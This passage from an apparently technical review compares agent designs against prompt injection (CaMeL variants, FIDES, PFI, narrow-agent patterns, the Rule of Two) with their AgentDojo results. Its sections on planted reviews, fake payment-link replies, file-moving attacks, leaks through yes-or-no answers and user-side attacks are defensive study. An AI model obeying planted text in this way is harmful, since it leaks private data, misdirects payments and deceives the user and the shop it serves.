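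Several successors keep the idea but change the structure. CaMeLoT adds checks on the program before it runs, which can find some violations before the agent acts. TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), uses one agent and a programming language whose type system tracks the labels. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. In TACIT's tests on AgentDojo, one attack was counted as successful. Text planted in the reviews of the hotel the user had chosen recommended a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, and AgentDojo counts this attack as successful if the answer names the attacker's hotel. Some of the successful attacks in AutoDojo may be of this kind.

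*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the separation to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its guarantee covers only the planned actions, so someone who controls what appears on the screen may still be able to change the data those actions use.

### FIDES and the cost of enforcing its policies

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, introduced FIDES. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance. The model can see trusted results. When it looks up an order, for example, it might see the date and price, but only a variable name in place of the note that the buyer typed.

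The planner can ask a quarantined model about a hidden value and store the answer in another variable. It can also reveal a value to itself, but then FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted. Two policies limit what happens next. A consequential call needs trusted inputs, although developers can exempt particular values, such as the body of a message. And the agent can send data out only if every recipient may read it:

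recipients ⊆ readers(data).

The researchers proved that this kind of tracking can prevent an agent from directly copying private data to places where an attacker could see it. The proof does not cover what an attacker could infer from which tools the agent calls. It also assumes that the labels are correct and that users, developers' instructions and tool descriptions can be trusted.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an undefended agent carried out 152 attacks, excluding cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly, and FIDES carried out none. When the researchers turned off the policies but still hid untrusted text, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner sometimes chose to read the hidden text and nothing then stopped it from acting.

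AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This tests whether FIDES enforces correct labels, but it is easier than real use, where a developer has to assign labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

The effect on completed tasks is larger than the paper's description of it, a "modest loss", suggests. These are averages of the four settings with GPT-4o:

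| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with FIDES's policies | 42% |
| FIDES with its policies | 50% |

Under the same policies, FIDES clearly beats an ordinary agent, which is blocked from most actions as soon as it reads anything untrusted. The advantage grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. The paper's 6.3-point figure for the loss compares FIDES using o1 with an ordinary agent when neither enforces policies, so users who want the protection have to accept a larger loss.

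Part of that loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies prevent. FIDES also needs extra model calls, but the researchers did not measure how much time or money these add.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a design called PFI that divides the assistant into two agents with different access tokens. The trusted agent can use all the tools but receives only identifiers, such as `#DATA0`, in place of untrusted text. The untrusted agent reads the text, and its token gives it access only to harmless tools, such as web search.

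PFI alerts the user when untrusted data is about to enter a privileged operation or the final answer. In the refund example, PFI would show the employee the new account number and its source before the payment is made. PFI also alerts the user when the trusted agent needs to follow untrusted text as instructions, for example if the user asked the agent to find an installation guide online and follow it.

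Kim and colleagues changed some of AgentDojo's tasks and added attacks that give the agent false information but no instructions. In their main comparison, at least one attack succeeded in 81.44% of tasks with an ordinary agent and in none with PFI. The ordinary agent completed 12.37% of tasks safely, and PFI completed 61.86% safely. If attacks are disregarded, the ordinary agent completed 81.44% of tasks.

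Kim and colleagues count an attack as blocked if PFI alerts the user, so the zero means that no attack succeeded without a warning. A user who approved the payment to `acct_5521` would still lose the money.

PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks about every tool call. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but this is almost inevitable because they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged operation, even if the data is harmless. Someone who used PFI for 20 tasks a day would see about 30 alerts, probably nearly all about harmless data.

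Kim and colleagues also found that PFI raised the average time per task on AgentDojo from 5.45 to 8.91 seconds and the cost from 1.6 to 3.0 cents. On a benchmark of file-management tasks, it took more than three times as long as the ordinary agent and cost almost four times as much. One reason is that the trusted agent kept trying new commands when the untrusted agent could not answer its question.

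| Design | Protection against untrusted text | Attack results | Tasks completed, against an undefended agent | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-model pattern | It never reaches the model that calls tools | Not tested by Willison | Not tested by Willison | Not measured |
| CaMeL | It cannot add calls or supply values that a policy reserves for trusted sources | Provable security within its policies | 77% against 84% | About 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens |
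| FIDES, with GPT-4o | It cannot cause calls that the policies reserve for trusted inputs | 0 successes against 152 | 50% against 84% | Not measured |
| PFI | It cannot enter a privileged operation without an alert | 0% of tasks against 81% | 62% against 81% | 63% more time, 88% more money |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the studies used different models, tasks and policies. In all of them, these designs stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, but agents completed fewer tasks as a result. Much of this drop comes from models misusing variables or writing incomplete programs. In PFI, improper handling of untrusted data caused 76% of the failures on tasks that an ordinary agent could complete. Better models should reduce these failures, but agents will still be unable to complete tasks that a policy forbids.

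### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower purposes and describe six patterns for doing so, including Willison's pattern and the kind of program CaMeL uses.

| Pattern | Version in the shop | What untrusted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
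| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | Which action runs, if the text is in the user's own message |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any emails | The values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and answers only whether it is a complaint | The answer about that email |
| Two models | The privileged model refers to emails by variable name | The contents of the variables |
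| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before anything reads the emails | The program's data, unless a policy stops it |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the customer's message before the model writes a reply | Which information the software looks up, but not how the model words the reply |

Fixing the list of tools gives limited protection if planted text can choose the values passed to them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has committed to using only commands for finding and moving files. Planted text could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A map-reduce design would prevent this if each model could answer only yes or no about a single file.

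Context minimization deals with a different attacker, the user. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software then removes the customer's message from the model's context. The model writes its reply from the search results alone, so it doesn't see the instructions when it decides what to offer.

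The paper applies the patterns to ten kinds of application but does not run attacks against them. Its arguments are convincing where the design rules out an attack, as when a model never sees the planted text. Without experiments, it is harder to judge how useful the narrower agents would be.

### Two rules of thumb

People who connect ready-made tools to an assistant usually can't rebuild it around one of these patterns. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns these users, among others, to avoid combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Vendors can fix their own products but not every combination that users make. Sometimes a single tool combines all three, such as GitHub's MCP server, which could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

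Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the third condition. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs to read untrusted text, access private data or internal systems, and take actions should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. A travel assistant could read websites and know the user's private details if someone confirmed every booking. A research assistant could read websites and fill in forms if it had no access to private data. A coding agent could change internal systems if it read only material from trusted authors.

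Willison welcomed the rule because his own warning covers only data theft. But in a section he added to *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe. Suppose the shop has an assistant that reads reviews and posts public replies but cannot see customer data. It has only two of the three properties, yet a planted review could get it to post a link to a fake payment page under the shop's name.

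The objection is right, and the other pairs have problems too. An assistant that reads reviews and private orders but cannot act may still give an employee false information. One that reads only trusted material may still refund the wrong order. Meta acknowledges such risks and says that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. The rule helps spot the most dangerous combinations, but neither it nor Willison's warning comes with a proof that following it makes an assistant safe.

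### When the next step depends on the text

An employee might reasonably tell the assistant, "Deal with the latest email about order 20417." The assistant cannot plan the right action without learning the email's contents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* classifies 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on data in this way, including more than 40% of the tasks in the banking and Slack settings. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that emphasizes changing plans and helpful instructions from third parties. Strict separation is probably less practical for such work than AgentDojo makes it look.

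One solution is to restrict the quarantined model's answer. It could read the email and reply only "refund", "replacement" or "ask staff", and the program could handle each case. The sender can choose any of the three, so the shop has to make all of them acceptable. A refund to the original card might be acceptable, but a refund to an account named in the email would not be. FIDES supports such restricted answers, but the researchers left them out of their AgentDojo tests.

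Restricted answers can also leak information, as ChatGPT's choice between fixed web addresses did. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a plan sends the number 1 if the quarantined model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Both numbers are constants in the program, so a system that labels only copied data allows either message, and the recipient learns the answer. An attacker cannot add choices to a finished program, but a program that goes through an inbox may already contain many, and 16 yes-or-no choices are enough to identify any of the shop's 40,000 orders.

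Blocking every such leak would make most agents useless. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) observes that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and recommends that reviewers focus on the places where they do. In the shop, a reviewer would need to know which answers from the quarantined model can affect an action and how often.

### False summaries and wrong labels

The designs restrict what untrusted text can do, but they don't ensure that it is true. If an employee asks for a summary of a complaint, planted text could make the quarantined model write that the customer has already returned the item. The employee might then approve a refund for something the customer still has, even though the assistant followed every policy.

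A stricter policy could require every message to contain only trusted content, but then the assistant could not send anyone a summary of an email. Labeling the summary as untrusted is more practical, if the employee knows what the label means. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a draft written by a quarantined model could carry hidden instructions to the next person's assistant.

Policies can also be wrong. Suppose the shop labels its whole product database as trusted because it runs the database, forgetting that sellers write the descriptions. The interpreter would then accept an account number from a seller's description as readily as one from the payment records. The experiments provide little evidence of how often developers would make such mistakes, because the researchers wrote the policies for benchmarks whose tools and data they could examine in full.

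Policies need continuing maintenance, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges is a burden on users. A classifier could reduce this work by checking documents for planted instructions and marking those it finds clean as trusted. The FIDES paper mentions this option but warns against relying on it too heavily. If an attacker fooled the classifier, every later check would treat the attacker's text as trusted.

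### When the user is the attacker

Willison's pattern, FIDES and PFI all depend on the user being trustworthy. That is reasonable for a personal email assistant, whose user gains nothing by tricking it into reading email they can already open, but much less reasonable for the shop's public chat window.

Suppose a customer types "Show me order 20418", and that order belongs to a neighbor. The number came from the user, so FIDES labels it as trusted, and the lookup satisfies the rule for consequential calls. FIDES's standard policies check tool calls but not replies to the user, so the customer would see the order. The label correctly records where the number came from, but the customer still has no right to see the order.

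The shop could also check that the customer is among the order's permitted readers before displaying it. This would work, but it is ordinary access control and needs the same record of who owns each order. For a furniture retailer's chatbot that can return or cancel orders, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise suggest asking customers for their credentials when the model tries to act, or preventing the model from reaching anyone else's data during the session. Per-call authorization applies such a check to each action.

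Honest users can break the assumption too. Willison warned in 2023 that they might copy text from a malicious website into the chat, where the assistant would treat it as the user's own request.
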